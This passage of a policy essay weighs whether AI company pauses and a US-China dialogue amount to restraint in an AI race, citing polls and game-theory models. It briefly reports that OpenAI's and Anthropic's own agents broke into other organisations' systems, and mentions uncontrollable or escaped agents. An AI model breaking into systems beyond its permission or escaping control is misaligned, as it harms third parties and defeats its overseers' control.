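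Polls suggest that Americans are more cautious about AI than their government. Besides the poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Chinese people seem more optimistic. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services.

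These answers are some evidence about perceived risk, but very little about the payoffs in a race. Someone who wants slower development may change their mind if told that China will continue at full speed. The Ipsos question is also about everyday products, which people can like while fearing superintelligence. All three polls were taken before the July attack, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's opinion.

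Public opinion has had little visible effect on American policy towards an AI slowdown. Trump promised to oppose "globalist" regulation weeks after his party lost ground in the midterm elections. Voters may care about AI but care more about prices or immigration, and a poll only about AI can't measure this. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, so public opinion probably affects policy even less there.

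### Whether the company pauses helped rivals

Gan's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead a developer could lose by pausing. In his main example, a six-month lead shrinks to 5.6 months after a complete stop of two weeks, and to about 4.7 months after one of six weeks. The real pauses probably reduced the lead by less, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only some of their work.

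Published estimates of China's lag range from three to eight months, so nobody could detect a change of a few weeks. A News reports that the November chip rule has also slowed some Chinese models. If the gap is unchanged, the pauses may have had no effect on it, or the chip rule may have offset their effect.

If one American company paused, other American companies would probably benefit first, since they have more chips than their Chinese rivals and can hire from the same pool of people as the company that paused. The American lead depends on the best model any American company has, so a pause at OpenAI would do little to reduce it if Anthropic or Google kept going. A law that stopped all of them would be a much more severe test of the objection that restraint gives China the lead.

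OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work within months of each other, which resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But each company had found that its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and each could have slowed its work for that reason without considering what the other did.

### Whether the incidents led to mutual restraint

The July attack can't have caused the decision to hold a dialogue, since Trump and Xi had made it in May. But the attack may have changed the dialogue's purpose. In May Bessent emphasised non-state actors, and by September he was also talking about uncontrollable agents and a way to report incidents. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly what one official said on different occasions.

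The result so far is closer to crisis management than to mutual restraint. Neither country has agreed to train smaller models, delay a release or let inspectors into a data centre. Over the same months, the United States tightened its chip rules and China proposed new export controls. These controls might help keep hacking tools from criminals, which the United States also wants, but each government is deciding alone what to restrict.

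Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the Preemption world in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where both countries race out of fear of losing. It also fits a stag hunt in which neither side yet trusts the other. The two games would produce the same behaviour unless someone offered a pause with good verification.

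Five months is also a short time to judge by, given how slowly American and Soviet missile inspections developed. Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without the attack on Hugging Face. The two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan, any of which could explain why they wanted to appear cooperative.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it may not survive a trade dispute. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the governments still warned each other about an escaped agent after the truce collapsed, that would be much better evidence that the channel works than another friendly summit.
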